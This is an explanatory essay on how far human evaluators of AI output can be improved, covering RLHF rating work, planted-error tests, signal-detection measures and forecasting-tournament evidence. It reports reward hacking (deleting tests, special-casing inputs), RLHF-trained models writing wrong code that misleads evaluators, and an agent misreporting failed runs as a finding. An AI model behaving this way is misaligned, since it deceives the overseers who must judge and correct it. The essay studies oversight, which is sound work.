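# How far human evaluators can be improved to keep pace with stronger AI

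## What human evaluators do and why their ability matters

A human evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or conduct is correct, good or safe. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, depend on evaluators to rate the replies a model learns from, test new models before release, and check work a model has finished. The developer then acts on these judgments by adjusting the model towards what the evaluators liked, releasing it, or putting its code into use.

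Human evaluation works as long as evaluators can tell good work from bad. That gets harder as models take on longer and more specialised tasks, and models are improving much faster than people. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Many proposed remedies give the evaluator help from another AI system. A separate question is how much better the evaluators themselves could become, and how much AI progress that would offset.

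### Where human judgement enters

Developers usually use human ratings to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the steps. People judge a batch of the model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. An algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The evaluators' habits, including bad ones, therefore affect many outputs that no person has looked at.

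The work is fairly routine. Cox (2026) uses internal documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* to describe how hundreds of OpenAI contractors do it. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies from ChatGPT. The things to watch for include flattery and replies in which the chatbot presents itself as a person. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among its crowd workers' tasks.

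*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document Cox obtained. Another layer of reviewers checks the contractors' work. One person who had rated outputs for various AI companies told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is a single anonymous account, but careless ratings train a reward model just as careful ones do unless a reviewer catches them, so evaluators' effort matters as well as their skill.

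Before a model is released, evaluators focus more on danger than on quality. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics assessed an OpenAI model by hand. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. With the outer safeguards off, it occasionally included hazardous material in its answers, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. Evaluators need some knowledge of virology to tell whether such an answer is hazardous or correct.

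OpenAI had expert humans and external testers look for gaps in the same model's safeguards, and also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for ways round them. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports how the model responded to requests that came partly from human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into doing harm. Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house but says that input from outside evaluators informs its launch decisions. People therefore still supply part of the evidence companies use to make decisions, even though machines do much of the searching.

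Audits of finished work look more like ordinary professional review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a software project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. Most of the changes had already passed an automated test suite, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

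The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted among the changes under review, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Expert reviewers working in their own repositories disagreed with the projects' earlier decisions about a third of the time. METR does not read the result as a fixed limit on the AI systems, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt at each task, with no feedback.

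Audits may come to matter most where nobody can assume that the AI system is trustworthy. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, describes a set-up in which automated filters flag suspicious activity and a human auditor confirms any costly response. The auditor may never have seen the code before. Nearly everything flagged will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare item that is not.

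### How a missed error becomes a rewarded one

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. Its program stores 0 as the largest number so far, then goes through the list and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. An evaluator tests the program on the lists 3, 7, 2 and 10, 4, gets 7 and 10, and approves it without trying negative numbers. But the program returns 0 for the list −5, −2, and 0 is not in that list.

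In ordinary quality control, this slip would let one faulty item through. In training, it also makes similar programs more likely, because the algorithm receives only the approval and responds as it would to a correct program. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the same point about training in which automated tests supply the reward, where any behaviour that earns the reward is reinforced, whether or not it solves the problem. Known tricks include deleting the tests, writing special answers for the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal of success. Such behaviour is called reward hacking.

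Wen and colleagues measured what happens to human evaluators when a model trains on a signal that shares their weaknesses. They separate three easily confused quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and the automatic score that stands in for the person during training. Training raises the automatic score. If that score misses the same errors as the person, human approval can rise with it while correctness stays the same.

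In a pilot for the programming part of the study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore trained a model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests available. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas those from the original model typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues found that the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

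The most direct evidence for the value of good evaluators comes from a further comparison, in which the researchers rewarded the model for passing the full test suites, about 34 tests per problem. With this better signal, the model's programs became more correct and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the models were small and the training signal came from an automatic imitation of the evaluators, not the evaluators themselves. All the students were also experienced in Python, so the study leaves open whether more skilled evaluators would have been misled less often.

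### Four reasons for error, and a possible threshold

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why people misjudge questions. People have cognitive and ethical biases. When asked a direct question, they tend to answer with a quick intuitive judgement where slower deliberation would serve better. They may also lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law, and some questions call for more specialisms than any one person has. People also have limited cognitive capacity, so a question such as how to design the best transit system for a city may require too much computation, especially in a short time.

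The remaining reason is that what counts as correct may depend on local facts about a community, which no one can work out from general intelligence alone. Irving and Askell's example is the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half, while in another the answer might differ. An experimenter could discover this by asking earlier players what one *should* return, but not by asking what most people do return.

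Irving and Askell hold that a right answer still exists in all these cases. It is roughly the answer the person would give if they knew their own biases, had access to all the world's knowledge, and had unlimited time to think. They concede that this ideal doesn't fit well with how people actually reason, but it does provide a goal for improving evaluators.

The ability of human judges also matters when an AI training method depends on them. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have invented and check a fact once a debater points to it, so honest argument wins and training favours it. A judge who welcomes any evidence for what they already believe will reward the debater who supplies it, however misleading it is. Debate would therefore amplify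 the judge's strengths or weaknesses, and would work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it.

Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition" and list ways it could be wrong. The zone between success and failure might be very wide. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them. Irving and Askell also did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

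Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority voting among judges who err independently helps when each is right more than half the time and hurts when each is right less than half the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A modest gain in individual ability that crosses the one-half threshold therefore turns voting from harmful to helpful. Real judges do not err independently, and nobody has found a comparable threshold for debate. But if a similar threshold exists, the ability of the unaided person matters even to a developer who plans to rely heavily on AI help.

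### What remains open

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. AISI takes its list of open questions largely from their paper, and assumes a model that knows more about the task than its raters do and outputs whose quality can in principle be determined, even if the raters cannot see it immediately.

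AISI asks whether developers should weight ratings by confidence. They could discount choices a rater felt unsure about, or discount raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. AISI also asks whether pooling several raters' verdicts improves the model that learns from them, and whether raters should discuss an item before rating it. Earlier research suggests that discussion can have an outsized effect on a group's accuracy, and AISI wants to know whether this also applies to judging AI outputs.

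Giving raters more time to reflect means collecting fewer verdicts. A thousand hours of rating yields 6,000 verdicts at ten minutes each but 2,000 at half an hour, so the extra time has to improve each verdict enough to make up for the lost data. Spreading that time evenly across verdicts is probably a mistake. In theory, people should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that more thought will not help, and AISI asks whether raters can learn to do this.

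### The human contribution on its own

Much of the rest of AISI's list concerns AI assistance, meaning any help to the evaluator from a learned model, such as critiques, debates, summaries or lessons drawn from AI play. In two question-answering tests, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they themselves did unaided. Because assistance can help this much, measuring the people requires excluding it. If an assisted team improves from one year to the next, the gain may come from the assistant, and one can't tell from the score alone. Some current practice also excludes AI assistance. The OpenAI contractors' reviewers in Cox's report may not use AI in their work, including Grammarly and machine translation. Excluding AI assistance still leaves decision aids, which are fixed tools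 that structure or check a judgement without a learned model. These include checklists, scoring guides, formulas and proof checkers, which are programs that verify each step of a mathematical argument by set rules.

Six ways to get better evaluators remain. An organisation can choose its evaluators more carefully, train them, give them more time, organise them into teams, or equip them with decision aids. In principle, it could also enhance their cognition with drugs, brain stimulation or implants, or wait for genetic selection to change a later generation. These methods address different weaknesses. Careful selection and mixed teams can bring in missing knowledge, while extra time or a proof checker eases limits on capacity. Where correctness depends on a community's norms, choosing evaluators who know that community probably helps most.

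This is hard to test, as Irving and Askell saw early, because human judgement matters most where there is no other source of truth to score the judges against. They suggest starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

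## Measuring how good evaluators are

Irving and Askell's suggestion leads naturally to a planted-error test. An organiser collects pieces of work whose correct verdict she already knows, plants mistakes in some of them, and counts how many the evaluators find. Anyone who wants to select, train or equip evaluators needs a test like this first, because otherwise they can't tell whether these steps worked.

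### Building the test

To run the test, the organiser must know the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each item, independently of the evaluators. Sometimes a machine can supply it. In their programming study, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem. In their reading study, evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and the correct answers came from three to five people who had read without a time limit. People can supply the ground truth in this way only while they are clearly better placed than the evaluators.

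*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made test material in five collections of sound and flawed solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. Experts checked the solutions and marked the errors, so researchers can score separately whether a judge called a solution flawed and whether the judge found the flaw that the expert had marked. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models this way, but the distinction applies equally to people. An evaluator who rejects a wrong proof over a harmless slip in notation is right by luck, and will probably miss a wrong proof with tidy notation. Evaluators should therefore say where the mistake is.

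Evaluators should also rate each criterion separately, because a single score for "quality" would hide what they based it on. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds in which people rated chatbot answers. They found that the raters often failed to separate correctness from relevance, consistency and other criteria, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

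The evaluators should see sound and faulty items mixed together, without knowing how many are faulty. A plain verdict on each item is enough for the basic calculation, but evaluators who also state their confidence give the organiser more information. If they state it as a probability, the organiser can also calculate a Brier score, the squared error that forecasting tournaments use. Developers can turn choices between two outputs into Elo ratings, which express the odds that one side beats the other, but such choices are less useful here because people may prefer the better of two wrong answers.

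The number of planted errors limits how precisely the organiser can measure an evaluator's hit rate. An evaluator who finds 11 of 26 errors could have a true hit rate of roughly 25% to 60%. Even with 100 planted errors, the margin is about ten percentage points either way, so ranking individual evaluators takes far more material than comparing two large groups.

Finally, the organiser has to repeat the test whenever the AI system changes. A hit rate measures how often particular people catch particular kinds of error, and a new model may make different kinds.

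### Telling ability from readiness to object

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve experts, all with university degrees and teaching experience, scored twelve videos on ten of these qualities. They first worked alone, then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

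After screening, 26 planted errors remained, and Dong and colleagues compared these with 80 of the AI's scores that were within a point of ground truth. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors (their hit rate) and 10% of the sound scores (their false-alarm rate). They caught larger errors more often, flagging 55% of the planted scores that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. They also caught a higher share of the planted scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), but only nine were too generous, so the difference could be chance.

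A hit rate means little on its own, since somebody who objects to everything has a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from the general readiness to object. The idea is that every item gives the evaluator some impression of wrongness. The impression is usually stronger for faulty items but varies from item to item, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound items and one for faulty ones. The evaluator flags anything above a personal threshold. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

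d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre. For Dong's experts, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, or about 1.1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Someone who catches 90% of errors with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6.

An evaluator with 70% hits and 27% false alarms would have almost the same d′ as these experts. This evaluator would look far better on hits alone, but only because they flag errors more readily. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious therefore helps less than it seems to. With a d′ of 1.13, the experts could catch 80% of the errors only by also flagging about 39% of the sound scores.

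Dong and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on the threshold between agreeing and objecting. For a planted error and a sound score picked at random, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. A d′ of 1.13 would predict 79%, so the two-curve picture fits reasonably well here. All these figures pool twelve people whose thresholds may have differed, and pooling tends to make d′ slightly lower than a typical individual's.

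### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were faulty, and at that rate 59% of the experts' flags were correct. In real use, errors may be much rarer. Suppose 20 items in 1,000 (2%) are faulty and the evaluators perform exactly as Dong's experts did.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound items | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

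Only 9 of the 107 flags, about 8%, are correct. The evaluators are as sensitive as before, but sound items now outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. An organiser who had looked only at the test, where most flags were correct, would not expect so many false alarms.

The percentage of correct verdicts is even more misleading when errors are this rare. These evaluators would judge about 89% of the items correctly, but someone who approved everything without looking would get about 98% right and find no errors.

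Reducing false alarms can therefore help as much as finding more errors. Doubling the hit rate to 88% or halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would each raise the share of correct flags from 8% to about 15%. Cutting false alarms to 1% while still catching 44% of errors would make nearly half the flags correct, but that would require a d′ of about 2.2. If Dong's experts merely became more reluctant to object until their false-alarm rate fell to 1%, they would catch only about 12% of the errors.

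Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what following up on a flag involves. If a second check takes five minutes, checking all 107 flags takes about nine hours and finds nine errors, which is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous. If each flag means shutting down a system, 8% is probably unacceptable.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong's experts often noticed an error without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score contained a planted error, only slightly more than the 17% they revised where the AI's score was sound. The low rate of revision after a planted error is partly desirable, because an expert whose first score was right should keep it when the AI offers a wrong one.

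A test should record both whether evaluators notice an error and whether they change their verdict because of it, since they can do the first without the second. A developer who collects only final ratings will not know that an evaluator had doubts. If evaluators are good at spotting errors but do not change their verdicts, more training in spotting errors will not help the model that learns from those verdicts.

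### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Ground truth is hard to obtain, but agreement between evaluators can be measured without it. Disagreement can put a lower bound on their error rate. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. If every change has a right verdict, either the old or the new verdict was wrong in each of these cases, so the average error rate across both sets of verdicts was at least 16%. High agreement does not show that evaluators are accurate, because they may all make the same mistakes.

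One video in EduPanel explains meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator says DNA is copied during a stage called Prophase I, but the cell copies its DNA before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. This is a shared error, a mistake that several evaluators make on the same item for the same reason, so voting does not remove it. Across all the items, the experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

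Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their programming study. Their evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The verdicts also correlated more strongly with the two-test rule that stood in for the evaluators during training (0.59) than with correctness. People who all try a few easy inputs will approve many of the same faulty programs, and their agreement then comes from that shared habit.

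Ground truth can have the same problem. In EduPanel, a single researcher set the ground truth after seeing the experts' ratings and the AI judge's comments. Dong and colleagues tried four other definitions based on averages of the experts' own ratings, and the experts separated planted errors from sound scores about equally well under each. This gives some reassurance about the researcher's judgement, but the comparison could not have exposed a mistake that all twelve experts shared.

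### How well unaided evaluators do

For their reading study, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the answer a model chose, with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

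Before reinforcement learning, the evaluators approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers. After training against a reward model built from human judgements on the same kind of task, they approved 65.1%, a rise of 24.1 percentage points. A reward model built from general chatbot preferences led to a similar rise, from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming study, the rise was 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues call these false positives because the evaluator approved something wrong. Here they count as misses, so the hit rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading comparison and from 70% to 52% in programming.

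The programming figures suggest that the evaluators became less able to tell correct programs from wrong ones, rather than just more generous. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4 points. The share of correct programs hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Evaluators who had only become more generous would have approved more of the correct programs too.

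*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on part of this study. Its review of the code found that training had cut the reading passages so short that an estimated 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passages. Under these conditions, the model being trained could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. With these faults fixed and a newer model that could take in the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

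Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. Their result makes the original study weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The study is better evidence of how well evaluators judge, because after the model was trained, people approved most of its wrong answers, whatever had led it to write them. Both models are also very old by the standards of the field.

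Haste may explain some of these errors, since three minutes is not long. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much longer. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from or into Lojban. For each question, a participant first gave a probability for each answer, then saw the answer and explanation of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half the participants also received research advice from GPT-4, which counts as AI assistance, so only the other half are relevant here.

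GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants without its advice each spent around 16 hours on the task and, after their research, answered 74% correctly, about the same as if they had believed GPT-4 every time.

Worse, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and counted this in its favour. Recchia and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The participants' reasoning may have been partly reasonable, since they knew that the AI was usually right, and a failed search for contradictions is weak evidence that there are none. But that evidence is very weak when the searcher doesn't know the field well enough to recognise a contradiction.

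The same paper reanalyses the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the assistant, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the AI. This pattern did not appear in the reading task, where participants could not have known the answers in advance.

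This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, a model gets a share m right, and the questions the person knows are no easier for the model than the rest. If the person answers those questions and accepts the model's answers to the others, the pair gets k + (1 − k)m right, which beats the model alone by k(1 − m). If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the pair scores 68%, a gain of eight points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain is one point. It would be even smaller if the person knew mainly the easy answers, as people usually do. The person also never checks an answer they did not already know. Evaluators should therefore have to score higher than they would by always trusting the model, which Recchia's participants did not do.

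### What experts can still find

Those participants mostly knew little about the subjects they were judging. People judging the kind of work they do every day can still find plenty of faults in the output of the best current models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and has people grade the results by the standard it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

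Recognising one of the faults takes some familiarity with how experiments on AI models go wrong. In a pilot experiment reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed that finding.

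Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in a November round. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a leading benchmark score did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from an employee.

Results for freelance work are similar. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI system's work on real projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good on 15.8% of projects and worse on the rest. Having a professional's version to compare against presumably makes faults easier to see.

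The scope for such findings is shrinking. The best system scored only 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index first came out. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Neither project planted any errors, so neither can give a hit rate for evaluators. They show only which faults the graders found, and any mistake that no grader recognised would have raised the model's score.

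### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A planted-error test counts misses only among errors that somebody could think of or recognise, and these tend to resemble human mistakes. The screening in EduPanel shows how this can make evaluators look better than they are. Dong and colleagues left out any planted error that could not be verified from the video itself, so that they could be sure of the correct verdict. This was sensible, but it removed the kind of error that all twelve experts missed in the meiosis video. The experts would probably catch fewer than 44% of all the errors that an AI judge's scores could contain.

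Collections such as *FindTheFlaws* draw on a wider range of errors. Some come from AI models told to insert a flaw, some from experts, and some from questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong. An expert still had to recognise and describe each error before it could be used as a test.

A strong model's own mistakes may look quite different from planted ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often began by looking for code likely to fail on edge cases, such as reading past the end of a list. The model made fewer of these mistakes after training. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators fell back on running their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. If the researchers had planted ordinary edge-case errors instead, the evaluators would probably have done well, and the results would have overstated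 how well they could catch the model's own mistakes.

One partial remedy is to test evaluators on errors that the current model makes by itself. Evaluators can judge the model's work first, and the organiser can then score their verdicts against a slower check, such as a full set of tests for a program or a proof checker for a proof. This keeps the test close to the errors that matter now. However, it leaves out errors that the slower check also misses, and a stronger model may make more of those, so the measured hit rate is likely to be too high.

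## What forecasting tournaments achieved with training, teams and selection

Forecasting avoids part of the problem with planted errors, because nobody has to know the right answer when setting the question. People state how likely an event is, then wait to see whether it happens. The Good Judgment Project, a research group led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used forecasts like these in some of the most extensive experiments on improving human judgement. The group tried training, teamwork and selection on the same questions, which makes it possible to compare what each added.

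### The tournament and its score

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which rival research groups forecast world events. IARPA chose the questions, so the groups could not pick ones that suited their methods. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Another was about a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. The first two years had 199 questions, which stayed open for just over three months on average.

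About 1,600 people submitted probability forecasts to the project in the first year, and some 650 others traded in prediction markets. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards gave them an incentive to be accurate.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the score with someone who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and therefore a 10% chance of not happening.

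If the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it does not: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. The more common modern version counts only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q can expect a score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², where lower is better, and this is lowest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.50 if they report 90%.

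The project scored every forecast daily and averaged the results, so being right early improved a forecaster's score. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, give the example of a forecaster who says 60% for fifteen days and 85% for the next fifteen, before the event happens. The forecaster scores 0.32 a day in the first half and 0.045 in the second, for an average of about 0.18.

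### The training and the teams

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to keep the probabilities of rival outcomes from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in those cases. It also taught them to average several estimates where they could find them, and to guard against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

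One first-year question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the rate for past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams' reasoning had been sensible, but chance events like this even out only over a great many questions.

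The researchers also randomly assigned people to different ways of working. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see how the crowd's forecasts were distributed, and others joined teams of up to 25 (15 in the second year). Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website, but they entered their own forecasts and did not have to reach a consensus. They also received advice on constructive criticism and standards of evidence, so even the "untrained" teams had some instruction.

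At the end of the first year, the project called the top 2% of participants superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

### What each step added

For questions that stayed open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues report the second year's average scores for three stages between opening and closing.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
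| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, untrained people working alone scored 0.39. Probability training cut that score by about 8%, to 0.36. Working in a team without training cut it by 18%, to 0.32, and combining training with teamwork cut it by 28%, to 0.28. Superforecasters scored 0.19, about half the untrained individuals' score.

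These scores are easier to grasp as probabilities. On questions with two outcomes, a forecaster who always gave 56% to what eventually happened would score 0.39, and one who always gave it 63% would score about 0.28. The superforecasters' 0.19 corresponds to 69%, so even the best group was far from knowing what would happen.

The gains also look substantial when measured by how far ahead people could forecast. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question (0.25) as untrained people working alone were in the last week (0.26). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a similar comparison from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

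Forecasters chose which questions to answer, and the raw averages in the table do not correct for that. For their main tests, Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with others on the same question. Forecasters who were trained, worked in teams or belonged to the elite groups still did better. Superforecasters also answered more questions than members of regular teams (95 against 61), so they did not get their scores by answering only a few easy ones.

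The size of the benefit from ordinary teams is less certain than the table suggests. Horowitz and colleagues analysed the second and third years and found that regular teams did only slightly better on average than people working alone, while elite teams did far better than both. Discussion seems to matter more than seeing other people's forecasts. In the middle period of the first year, untrained people scored 0.39 if they could see the crowd's forecasts and 0.40 if they could not, while untrained team members scored 0.33.

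### Training held up, but experience alone did not help

The project compared trained and untrained forecasters in each of its four years, using courses that took about an hour at most. Among individual forecasters who answered more than 30 questions, the trained ones scored better every year. In the first year, the gain was 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training. It was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The later courses added graphics, extra quizzes and a module on political science, but the gains were smaller.

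The second-year figure may even be too low, since the untrained group that year included people who had taken scenario training the year before.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of the taught principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Those who ticked comparison classes (reference classes) did best, with an average score of 0.17 against 0.26 for the next-best principle. The political science principles showed no such benefit. However, forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with an obvious set of past cases may be easier.

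Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve forecasters' performance, even though they had already spent months forecasting and seeing their scores. Forecasters who revised their estimates more often on each question did do better, so effort on individual questions may have helped.

### How far superforecasters were found and how far they were made

The project randomly assigned forecasters to the first four groups in the table, so those groups can be compared fairly. But it selected superforecasters for their results, so the difference between 0.28 for trained teams and 0.19 for superforecasters reflects both the ability superforecasters already had and any benefit from working in elite teams.

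The best forecasters certainly had ability. AI Impacts reports that, across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. It also took few questions to identify good forecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted about 15 on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart.

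Ability alone cannot explain the superforecasters' results, though. Anyone who finishes in the top 2% has probably had some luck and should score a little closer to the average the next year. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, they should average only about 1.6 the year after. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters showed no such decline for two years running, and calls them "partly discovered and partly created".

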